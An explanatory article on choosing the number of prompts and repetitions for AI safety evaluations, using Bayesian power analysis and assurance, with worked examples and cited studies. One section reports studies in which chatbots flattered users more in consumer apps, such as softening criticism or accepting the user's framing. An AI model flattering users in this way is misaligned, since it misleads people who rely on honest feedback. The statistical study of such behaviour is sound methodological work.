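# Bayesian power analysis for choosing the size of AI safety evaluations

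## What must be decided before a safety evaluation runs

Bayesian power analysis is a way to choose the size of a study before collecting data. The planner states which values are plausible for the effect and the measurement noise, then calculates the probability that a study of a given size will achieve its aim. Designers of clinical trials use such calculations to decide how many patients to recruit. In AI safety, the study is an evaluation that tests how often a model does something unwanted, and its size is limited by the cost of producing and grading each of the model's answers.

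### Prompts and repetitions

Most safety evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the responses. Each item is a prompt, which may be a question, a harmful request or a long task that the model works through as an agent, using tools over many steps. A run is one answer or one attempt at an agent task.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example, with 500 prompts about risks to children such as grooming, sextortion and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Three language models grade every answer on a five-point scale, and a weighted average of their grades determines whether the answer is acceptable. The share of unacceptable answers estimates the tested model's failure rate, the probability that a run shows the unwanted behaviour. Across seven tested models, the estimates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

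Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request in one run and grant it in the next. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore ran all of CAREBench three times per model. Every planner has to choose the number of prompts, n, and the number of repetitions per prompt, K, which together require n × K runs per model. CAREBench took 1,500 runs per model, or 10,500 for all seven, and each run also needed three grading calls.

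Other designs rely on repeated attempts at a small number of tasks. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control a robot, has only six hazardous tasks, but each model attempts every task ten times in each condition and setting.

The value of repeating each prompt more times depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports two separate runs of 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the first with five answers per prompt and the second with 150. With thirty times as many answers, the overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts on which the model failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, but an evaluator who wanted a list of the dangerous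 prompts would have missed about half of them.

### What the runs cost

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, has published an example of how quickly runs add up. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a hypothetical suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item. A "task" here is a group of prompts, so n is 200,000 and K is 5. Testing one model takes a million calls, and comparing it with another model would take more. At an assumed price of one cent per call, the first million calls would cost $10,000.

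Agent runs are far more expensive, because the model may read and write millions of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, in a single attempt. Pilditch notes, as Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the same institute had in *HiBayES* (2025), that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of US dollars' worth of tokens. That is the upper end of the range. In the hacking tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. But Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one attempt at reproducing one scientific paper in the benchmark PaperBench at about $400, plus $66 for grading, and the benchmark has twenty papers.

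For whole suites the published figures look like this:

- One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).
- Testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs a median of roughly $800 in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).
- The leaderboard itself spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per run, and it bought only one repetition of each task. With eight, Hugging Face estimates, the bill would be about $320,000.

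When chat prompts cost a cent each, a planner can run more than necessary at little extra cost. With agents, the choice of n and K determines most of the budget. AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that as runs get more expensive, a team can afford fewer of them and loses more money on each one it wastes.

### From a count of failures to a credible interval

An evaluation that is too small also wastes money, because it may not answer the question. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer who has declared that a score above 25% on a test of dangerous capability is cause for concern. A model that scores 75% is clearly above that threshold, but a score of 24.9% or 25.1% can't be interpreted without knowing how far off it could be.

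Suppose that Model A answers 100 different prompts once each and fails on 10. The observed failure rate is 10%. The usual measure of how far such an estimate tends to stray from the truth is its standard error, the standard deviation that the estimate would show if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times. For a share p̂ observed in N independent runs it is

√( p̂(1 − p̂) / N ) = √( 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 ) = 0.03,

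or three percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the familiar 95% confidence interval, here 4.1% to 15.9%. Because N stands under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the failure rate before seeing the data. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It is written Beta(1, 1) and belongs to the beta family of distributions, which are easy to update because the analyst only has to add the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of safe answers to the second. Ten failures and 90 safe answers turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(11, 91). This new distribution is the posterior, which expresses what the analyst should believe after seeing the data. Its mean is 11/102, or 10.8%, slightly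 above the observed 10% because the prior pulls it towards 50%. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% credible interval from 5.6% to 17.5%, which means that, given the prior and the data, the true failure rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

A 95% confidence interval carries a different guarantee, although people often read it in the same way. If the evaluator repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In small studies, the usual formula falls slightly short of this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with set true rates and found that with 100 test items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down when a model never fails, because the standard error is then zero, which would wrongly imply that 100 safe answers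 prove the model perfect. Beta intervals of the kind above came close to their stated level, as did one non-Bayesian alternative, the Wilson interval.

Model B, the successor to A, takes a similar test and fails on 5 of 100 prompts. The same prior gives Beta(6, 96) and a credible interval from 2.2% to 11.2%. B's observed failure rate is half of A's, but the two intervals overlap widely. If the tests were independent, the posterior probability that B is safer than A would be about 90%. Whether that is high enough depends on the decision the test is meant to inform, and a developer who needed 97.5% would have needed more runs. Power analysis lets the developer find this out while planning the test, when the number of runs can still be changed.

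The calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, which is reasonable for 100 prompts answered once each. With ten prompts answered ten times each, answers to the same prompt would tend to resemble one another, and the interval from 5.6% to 17.5% would be too narrow for the failure rate across prompts in general. Such data call for a hierarchical model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate.

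### These exact prompts, or the prompts they stand for

How much the choice of prompts matters depends on what the evaluator is trying to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is a model's performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and the second is its performance on all potential items similar to those. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

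Two kinds of noise are at work. Within-prompt variance, written σ², comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt. Between-prompt variance comes from the prompts themselves: some are harder to handle safely than others, and another equally good set of prompts would have had a different mix. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as random draws from a large unseen population and adds the two together:

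variance of the average score = (between-prompt variance + σ²/K) / n.

Repetitions shrink only the second term. More prompts shrink both.

If the target is performance on these exact prompts, the first term drops out because no new prompts are drawn, and enough repetitions can make the estimate as precise as desired. If the target is the wider population, the first term stays, however many repetitions are run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no randomness in the answers. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, one model always gets the same 50 right and another always gets the same 52 right. The second model is certainly better by two on those 100 questions, but the gap is very weak evidence about such questions in general. The first model has a 50% chance of answering each newly drawn question correctly, so its score on a fresh set of 100 would vary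 with a standard deviation of five.

The same data can therefore support one conclusion but not the other. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For safety work the wider target is usually right, because people who misuse a model will not limit themselves to the benchmark's wording. Wang's exceptions are cases where the specific questions matter in themselves, such as a driving test with a published list of questions. The same applies to a developer checking that an update has not broken the handling of 50 known attacks. The wider target suits CAREBench, because its 500 public prompts are a sample from a larger pool and its makers intend to use others from that pool later. However, its published error bars show the standard deviation across three runs of the same 500 prompts,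 which reflects only within-prompt noise. This hardly matters when comparing a score of 2.3% with one of 58.0%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 all scored above 30% and close to one another, and 500 new prompts might well change their order.

The problem is worse when there are few prompts. In the simulated-robot setting of *SayDo*, pooled across models, 5% of attempts at one hazardous task were unsafe, compared with 98% at another. Running each of the six tasks another hundred times would give precise estimates for those six but little information about a seventh.

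The wider target has a weakness too. Miller calls the population hypothetical, and benchmark prompts are rarely drawn at random from any population a user would recognise. Language-model pipelines produced CAREBench's prompts, which then passed through several filters. An interval for the wider target covers more prompts made in the same way, but not the requests that real users send.

### The running example

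A developer has deployed Model A and is about to release its successor, Model B. An evaluator will run each of n prompts K times on each model and compare the results prompt by prompt. This paired comparison needs 2nK runs in total.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected failure rate of A | 10% |
| Expected failure rate of B | 5% |
| Between-prompt variance of the paired difference, ω² | 0.02 |
| Within-prompt variance of A, σ²_A | 0.05 |
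| Within-prompt variance of B, σ²_B | 0.03 |

These planning inputs are invented, and a real planner would have to defend each one. Any such set should be checked for consistency, and this one is consistent. A single run that fails with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so A's runs have a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Subtracting the 0.05 within prompts leaves 0.04 between them, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around an average of 10%. That is possible only if A handles most prompts almost perfectly and fails often on a few. Broadwater and Broadwater saw a similar pattern. Qwen gave no unsafe answer to 4,140 of the 5,694 prompts, with 150 tries per prompt.

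The same subtraction for B gives 0.0475 − 0.03 = 0.0175. If the two models' failure rates were uncorrelated across prompts, the variance of their difference would be the sum of these two variances, 0.0575. The input ω² = 0.02 is much lower because it is based on an assumed correlation of about 0.7, meaning that A and B tend to fail on the same prompts. This seems a fair guess for a model and its direct successor, but if the true correlation is lower, the planner will choose too few prompts.

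With both models on the same prompts, the variance of the estimated difference is (ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K) / n for the wider population. For these exact prompts it is the same expression without ω². With 500 prompts the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Repetitions K | Runs, both models | These exact prompts | Wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
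| 100 | 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The choice of target makes little difference to the standard error at one repetition, but changes it by a factor of five at a hundred. For the wider population, the standard error cannot fall below 0.63 with 500 prompts, however many times the models answer them. If each run were an agent attempt costing $10, going from ten repetitions to a hundred would cost another $900,000 and reduce this standard error from 0.75 to 0.64.

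## Power to detect a difference between two models

A planner can use the standard error to calculate how likely an evaluation is to show that Model B fails less often than Model A. In the classical calculation, the planner assumes a single value for the true difference between the models' failure rates. Bayesian versions build on the same arithmetic.

### False alarms and missed differences

Suppose the evaluator announces a difference only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This happens when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

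If the two models are equally safe, noise alone may push the observed difference past that limit. The probability of this false alarm is the false-positive rate, α, which is 5% under the 1.96 rule. If the models differ, noise may keep the observed difference inside the limit, and the evaluator will miss the true difference. For a true difference of a stated size, the probability of a miss is β, and the probability of detecting the difference is the power, 1 − β.

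The minimum detectable difference, δ, is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size detects with the stated power, usually 80%. A study can still detect smaller differences. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video-question methods, describes such effects as "only more often missed than found".

The 80% power target is a convention, and it may be too low for safety work. At 80% power, a developer testing whether an update has made a model more dangerous would miss one in five regressions of size δ.

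### Deriving the number of prompts

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts a paired comparison needs. Write V for the variance of the difference between the two models' average scores on one randomly drawn prompt:

V = ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B.

K_A and K_B are the numbers of repetitions for each model, and they need not be equal. The difference averaged over n prompts has a standard error of S = √(V/n). The evaluator needs a cut-off c and counts any observed difference larger than c as a finding. This cut-off has to meet two conditions.

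1. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference scatters around zero with standard deviation S. To keep false alarms at α, c must equal z_α/2 × S. Here z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, which is 1.96 when α is 5%. Half of α goes to each side because a false alarm can favour either model.
2. If the true difference is δ, the observed difference scatters around δ instead. For it to exceed c with probability 1 − β, c must lie z_β × S below δ. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84.

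Setting the two expressions for c equal gives δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × S, or 2.80 standard errors at the usual settings. Replacing S with √(V/n) and solving for n gives Miller's formula:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

The first factor depends only on how much risk of error the evaluator accepts. For a 5% false-positive rate, it is 7.85 with 80% power and 10.51 with 90% power, so 90% power takes about a third more prompts. The middle factor is the noise, and the best value of K depends on how much of that noise is ω², which repetitions can't reduce. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected.

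When the benchmark already exists and n is fixed, the planner can solve the formula for δ, which gives δ = (z_α/2 + z_β)√(V/n). Miller suggests doing this before deciding whether a benchmark is worth running.

For a fixed list of prompts, ω² drops out. With the running example's within-prompt variances, detecting a 5-point change in the average failure rate on a list of 50 known attacks would require six repetitions of each attack per model.

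### What pairing removes

The term ω² is small when the two models have trouble with the same prompts. Miller treats each score as the model's true average on that prompt plus a random error for the particular answer. With one answer each, subtracting B's score from A's gives a result with variance

Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) + σ²_A + σ²_B,

where x_A and x_B are the models' true failure rates on a prompt. The first three terms together are ω². The covariance, Cov(x_A, x_B), measures how closely the two rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. An unusually hard prompt raises both, and the subtraction cancels the part they share. If the evaluator gave each model its own set of prompts, nothing would cancel, and an unlucky draw of hard prompts for A could pass for a difference between the models.

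In the running example, failure rates vary across prompts with a variance of 0.04 for A and 0.0175 for B, and their covariance is 0.01875. With separate prompts and K = 1, V would be 0.04 + 0.0175 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.1375. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance, 0.0375, which reduces V to 0.10. It doesn't reduce the answer noise, 0.05 for A and 0.03 for B, because the models' random errors are independent even on a shared prompt.

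*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The factor in the running example is only 1.375, because 0.08 of the remaining 0.10 is answer noise. Kotawala credits Miller with the unpaired formula, but the formula Miller published is paired.

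### Miller's two examples

Miller's first example has no answer noise, because the evaluator reads off the probability that a model gives to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. Both σ² terms are therefore zero. Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and asks for 80% power to detect a difference of 3 percentage points:

n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969.

Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions.

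The value 1/9 seems to be a slip, however. Miller derives it from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have a variance of 1/12 for each model, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The covariance is then 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 would need a correlation of one third. Using 1/12 reduces the requirement from 969 questions to 727. As a round number, 1,000 is still reasonable advice, but this difference shows how much n depends on the correlation, which planners often have to guess.

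The second example adds answer noise of σ²_A = σ²_B = 1/6, the average for right-or-wrong scores when the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 198 questions, Miller reports that raising K from 1 to 10 cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. V is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.444 at one repetition and 1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60 = 0.144 at ten. Repetitions help this much because three quarters of the variance at K = 1 is answer noise. For 198 questions the formula actually gives 13.3 and 7.6 points, or 12.9 and 6.8 if ω² is 1/12; the published figures match 200 questions.

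The models in both examples score about 50% on average, where right-or-wrong scores vary most. Well-behaved models usually fail safety evaluations much less often, so their scores vary less, but the differences that matter also tend to be smaller.

### The running example needs 314 prompts

For Models A and B, V at one repetition is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.10 and the expected difference is 5 points, so

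n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 314.

The comparison takes 628 runs, which would cost about $6 for chat prompts at a cent each, or $6,280 for agent attempts at $10 each. Using separate prompts for each model would take 432 prompts per model, or 864 runs in total.

With 314 prompts, the standard error is 1.78 points and the cut-off is 3.50 points, or 11 prompts. If A fails on at least 11 more prompts than B, the evaluator announces that B is safer. If A's true failure rate is 5 points higher than B's, the evaluator will announce that B is safer in about four out of five such evaluations.

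Under the same assumptions, an evaluation with 100 prompts would have 80% power only for a difference of at least 8.9 points, so B would have to fail on about 1% of runs instead of 5%. With 500 prompts, the size of CAREBench, the minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points.

It helps to see where the information comes from. With one answer per prompt from each model, the planning inputs imply these probabilities:

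| | B fails | B is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| A is safe | 2.6% | 87.4% |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree, because prompts on which both fail or both are safe contain no evidence about which model is safer. The evaluator can expect only about 32 disagreements among the 314 prompts, with A alone failing on about 24 and B alone on about 8. The normal approximation behind the formula is rough with so few disagreements, so a careful planner would check the power by simulation.

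The minimum detectable difference therefore also depends on which two models the evaluator compares. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* calculates it as roughly 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the two systems disagree. For the running example, this formula gives 322 prompts rather than 314 because it leaves out a small correction. Some pairs of audited systems disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items. A 3.0-point gain between two such systems was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more often. A model and its direct successor may well disagree this rarely.

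### Close rankings and many models

Even very large benchmarks can be too small to detect the differences between models that people infer from them. MMLU-Pro is a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other in its top ten were smaller than the benchmark could detect with 80% power. After Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, six of the gaps were too small to detect.

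This standard is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, two models were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact version gave 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 limit. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. That helps in designing the next benchmark, but it adds no evidence about the two models because, as Kotawala acknowledges, comparing an observed gap with its own detectable difference only restates the p-value.

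Ranking several models raises another problem, because every pair of models is a separate opportunity for a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. In a test with six open models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, claims about which model ranked higher held up only if the analysis accounted for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons. The simplest adjustment for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of comparisons. Seven models, as in CAREBench, make 21 pairs. If each pair had the running example's variance and a 5-point difference, the correction would raise the requirement from 314 prompts to about 600.

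### How recent studies chose their size

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) explains its sample size in unusual detail. Klem and Peters asked whether chatbots flatter users more in the consumer app than through the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

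Klem and Peters used G*Power, a free calculator, to plan how many observations they needed to detect a difference between sycophancy rates of 50% and 57%. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the answer was 796 per condition. Miller's formula gives 794 if the covariance is set to zero. A second calculation, for a logistic regression with an odds ratio of 1.30 (roughly 50% against 56.5%), gave 1,839 observations in total. They chose 1,000 different prompts for each of two subsets of the benchmark. In the second subset, every prompt had two versions, one from each side of the conflict. They sent each prompt once per API setting and three times through the app, and collected 57,000 responses.

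Klem and Peters note that both calculations assumed independent observations, but the study put the same prompts to every system through both routes. They therefore treated the calculations as approximate benchmarks and grouped the responses by prompt in the final analysis. It is hard to tell whether the calculations overestimated or underestimated the number of observations needed. If the same prompts draw flattery through both routes, pairing the responses by prompt reduces that number. However, the calculations used a 5% false-positive rate for a single test, whereas the analysis corrected for 12 tests at once for three of the four kinds of sycophancy. With that correction, the study would have needed about 1,400 independent observations per condition.

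The study was large enough for most of what it found. Claude softened its criticism 31 points more often in the app, and DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same conflict 39 points less often there. But Gemini's tendency to accept the user's framing of a situation was lower in the app by only 5.2, 3.0 and 5.2 points in the three repetitions, and the 3.0-point difference was no longer significant after correction. The Gemini comparison was the only one of 16 whose conclusion changed between repetitions, and the difference was smaller than the 7 points the study had planned for.

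A second sycophancy study, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), had 200 observations per group for each of six models. According to its power appendix, the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power was a Cohen's h (a rescaled difference between two rates) of 0.28, or about 14 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%. Detecting an h of 0.20, or about 10 points, would have required 393 observations per group. The appendix therefore describes the tests of individual models as only moderately powered, between 42% and 80%, and bases the main claim on the pooled result.

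Repeating the same tasks can make a study look bigger than it is. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, a pilot suggested that 55 pairs of results per model would be enough for one of its two measures. The final study collected 468 pairs per model by running only 36 tasks 13 times each. Results from the same task were so similar that the variance was between 2.4 and 12.4 times what 468 independent pairs would have given. In the worst case, the 468 pairs gave as much information as about 38 independent pairs. The paper acknowledges this and notes that no calculation had determined the number of tasks. For one model, the observed effect of 27.6 points was smaller than the minimum detectable difference of 34.9.

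Evaluators also choose sample sizes for purposes other than comparing two models. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from AISI, calculated how many records of agent runs had to be checked for flaws such as leaked answers. Ruling out a flaw rate above 5% required about 75 human-graded records without a single flaw, and estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points required about 200 if it was below 10%. The researchers also wanted 100 confirmed flaws to measure how many their automated scanners caught, but struggled to find that many. These calculations, too, assumed that the records were independent.

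Official guidance now mentions power, but only briefly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends choosing the numbers of items and trials to balance statistical power against the budget. But it mainly covers capability tests. It excludes safeguard testing and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the subject of most safety comparisons.

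Developers do not always publish enough for outsiders to do the calculation. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra left out even the number of test items in an internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a small improvement on the benchmark is more than noise.

### One assumed difference

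In the running example, 314 is the right number of prompts if the true difference is 5 points, but the developer doesn't know the true difference. Halving δ quadruples n, because the formula divides by δ². The table keeps V at 0.10, although in practice V would change somewhat with the failure rates.

| True difference | Prompts needed for 80% power | Power with 314 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,849 | 9% |
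| 2.5 points | 1,256 | 29% |
| 4 points | 491 | 61% |
| 5 points | 314 | 80% |
| 7.5 points | 140 | 99% |

If B's true improvement is 2.5 points, an evaluation designed to detect 5 points will probably miss it. If the evaluation does detect it, the estimate will be too high, because only observed differences above 3.5 points count as findings. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) warns that underpowered evaluations of language software lead to overstated claims of improvement in this way, and offers a programming library for checking power in advance.

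The planner can instead set δ to the smallest difference that would change the decision, regardless of the difference they expect. If the developer would delay a release over a 2.5-point regression, the evaluation needs 1,256 prompts. This approach is sound when such a threshold exists and the budget allows it. But if each agent attempt costs $10, 1,256 prompts would cost about $25,000 instead of $6,280, and the extra money would be wasted if the true difference were 7.5 points.

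Whether it is worth spending depends on how plausible each row of the table is. The developer may have good evidence on that from earlier models, but the formula uses only a single value of δ. To use the evidence, the planner needs to put a prior distribution on the possible differences and average the power over it.

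## Assurance, or power averaged over a prior

The simplest way to average power over a prior is to list a few possible differences and weight each one. Suppose the developer thinks Model B's true improvement over Model A is equally likely to be 2.5, 5 or 7.5 percentage points. With 314 prompts, the evaluation has 29%, 80% and 99% power for these differences, an average of 69%. The average is below 80%, even though the expected improvement is still 5 points, because power falls by 51 points if the improvement is 2.5 points but can rise by at most 20 if the improvement is larger than 5.

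Statisticians call this average the assurance of the study. If the possible differences form a continuous range, the weighted sum becomes an integral:

A(n) = ∫ power(δ, n) π(δ) dδ.

Here power(δ, n) is the power of a study with n prompts when the true difference is δ. The design prior, π(δ), is the distribution of differences that the planner considers plausible.

### Origins in clinical trials

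David Spiegelhalter and Laurence Freedman brought the idea into trial design in 1986, using the opinions of a group of urological surgeons as the prior. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) gives a formula for it and applies it to CHART, a trial of a new radiotherapy schedule. The trial had 90% power if the schedule raised two-year disease-free survival from 45% to 60%. Averaged over a prior for the effect, the probability of a result in the schedule's favour was only 62%, and the probability of a significant result against it was 21%.

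The name "assurance" came later, when O'Hagan and Stevens (2001) used it in work on cost-effectiveness trials. *Assurance in clinical trial design* (O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell, 2005) defined it as the unconditional probability that a trial will yield a positive outcome, and argued that designers should often choose the sample size to reach a desired assurance instead of a desired power. Other authors call the same quantity predictive power, average power or probability of success. *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found twelve names for it, some of which other papers use for slightly different quantities.

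### The formula when everything is normal

Assurance usually has to be computed by simulation, but it has a short formula if both the design prior and the noise are normal. Let m and τ be the mean and standard deviation of the design prior, and let SE be the standard error of the estimated difference, √(V/n), as in the power calculation.

1. If the true difference is δ, the observed difference varies around δ with standard deviation SE.
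2. Before the study, δ is itself uncertain and varies around m with standard deviation τ.
3. The two sources of uncertainty are independent, so their variances add. Seen from the planning stage, the observed difference is normal with mean m and variance SE² + τ².
4. The evaluator announces that B is safer if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 × SE. The probability of this is

A = Φ( (m − 1.96 × SE) / √(SE² + τ²) ),

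where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula leaves out the small probability of a significant result in A's favour.

The power at the prior mean has the same numerator, but its denominator is only SE. The larger denominator in assurance brings the fraction closer to zero and the probability closer to 50%. As Spiegelhalter and Freedman noted, assurance therefore always lies between 50% and the power at the prior mean. It is lower than the power in a well-powered study and higher in a badly underpowered one.

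More prompts reduce SE but not τ. As n grows without limit, SE vanishes and assurance approaches

Φ(m/τ),

which is the prior probability that B is safer at all. No study can exceed this ceiling by more than the odd false alarm, because a large enough evaluation of a model that is not safer will almost never find that it is.

The design prior also can't be uninformative, because the formula gives an assurance that tends to 50% as τ grows, whatever the sample size. *Conditional assurance* (Temple and Robertson, 2021) compares this to tossing a fair coin, which doesn't help in deciding whether to pay for a study.

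### The running example needs 733 prompts

Suppose the developer's design prior for the difference between A and B is normal with a mean of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 3, or N(0.05, 0.03²). This prior puts 95% of the probability between −0.9 and 10.9 points, and just under 5% on B being more dangerous than A. With V = 0.10, it carries about as much information as 111 prompts (V/τ²), so the developer knows something about the difference, but not much.

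With 314 prompts and one repetition, SE is 0.0178, and

A = Φ( (0.05 − 0.0350) / √(0.0178² + 0.03²) ) = Φ(0.43) = 67%.

The table shows the same calculation for other sizes, with costs for agent attempts at $10 each.

| Prompts | Cost for both models | Power if the difference is 5 points | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 35% | 39% |
| 314 | $6,280 | 80% | 67% |
| 500 | $10,000 | 94% | 75% |
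| 733 | $14,660 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,256 | $25,120 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 3,230 | $64,600 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| no limit | – | 100% | 95% |

Reaching 80% assurance takes more than twice as many prompts as reaching 80% power. Going from 80% to 90% assurance multiplies the number of prompts by more than four and costs about $50,000. At 80% assurance, the evaluation would already almost certainly detect a 5-point difference, so nearly all of the extra money is spent in case the true difference is much smaller.

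The normal prior is a convenient approximation here. If A fails on 10% of runs, B can't improve on it by more than 10 points, yet the prior assigns larger improvements a probability of almost 5%. Cutting the prior off at 10 points would lower the assurance with 733 prompts only from 80% to 79%. But a normal prior this wide would make no sense if A failed on 1% of runs, because B could then improve on it by at most 1 point.

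The calculation also treats V as known, but a design prior can cover the noise as well as the difference. In *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, Golchi and Hagar (2025) regard this as one of the main attractions of the approach. With such a prior, the integral runs over several unknowns and usually has to be computed by simulation.

### The prior for planning and the prior for analysis

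So far the prior has been used only to choose n. The evaluator still analyses the results with an ordinary 95% confidence interval, so someone who rejects the developer's prior can accept the findings. Trial statisticians call this combination a hybrid design.

A fully Bayesian design has a second prior, the analysis prior, which the evaluator combines with the data at the end. Success is then defined by the posterior, for example as a probability of at least 97.5% that B is safer. The two priors may be identical, but the analysis prior is often much vaguer. With a flat analysis prior, the 97.5% rule gives the same cut-off as the confidence interval, so the assurance of 314 prompts remains 67%.

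Using N(0.05, 0.03²) for both design and analysis would raise the assurance to 78%. Because this prior already favours B, the evaluator could announce an improvement after observing a difference of 2.3 points instead of 3.5. But if the two models were equally safe, the evaluator would wrongly announce that B is safer about 10% of the time instead of 2.5%. A regulator would have good reason to object, because the developer's confidence in its own model would be counted as evidence for it.

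Assurance also differs from the probability that B is safer. In the example, the developer is 95% sure that B is safer before the evaluation starts. The assurance of 67% is the probability that 314 prompts will demonstrate that B is safer under the agreed rule. Assurance has no further role after the evaluation. If the observed difference is 4 points, the posterior probability that B is safer is 98.7% with a flat analysis prior and 99.7% with the developer's own prior.

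Spiegelhalter and colleagues argue that a clinical trial has to convince people with a range of reasonable opinions, including sceptics. The same applies to a safety evaluation that outsiders will read, so the evaluation may still be needed even if the people running it are already 95% sure.

### A stroke trial planned both ways

*Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two methods can differ in practice by replanning a trial called SPEEDY using the opinions of its two leaders. SPEEDY tests a new way for ambulance crews to send stroke patients to hospitals that can perform a thrombectomy, which removes the clot. The trial assigns whole ambulance stations, 150 in all, to the new pathway or to standard care. Its two main outcomes are the share of patients who receive a thrombectomy and the time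 until they receive it.

For the first outcome, the original calculation assumed that the share would rise from 13.2% to 21.6%, which required 894 patients for 90% power. Aloufi and colleagues asked the two leaders separately which values they considered plausible and turned the answers into design priors. The first leader's prior required 4,800 patients for 90% assurance, the second's required 1,650, and an equally weighted average of the two priors required 3,150.

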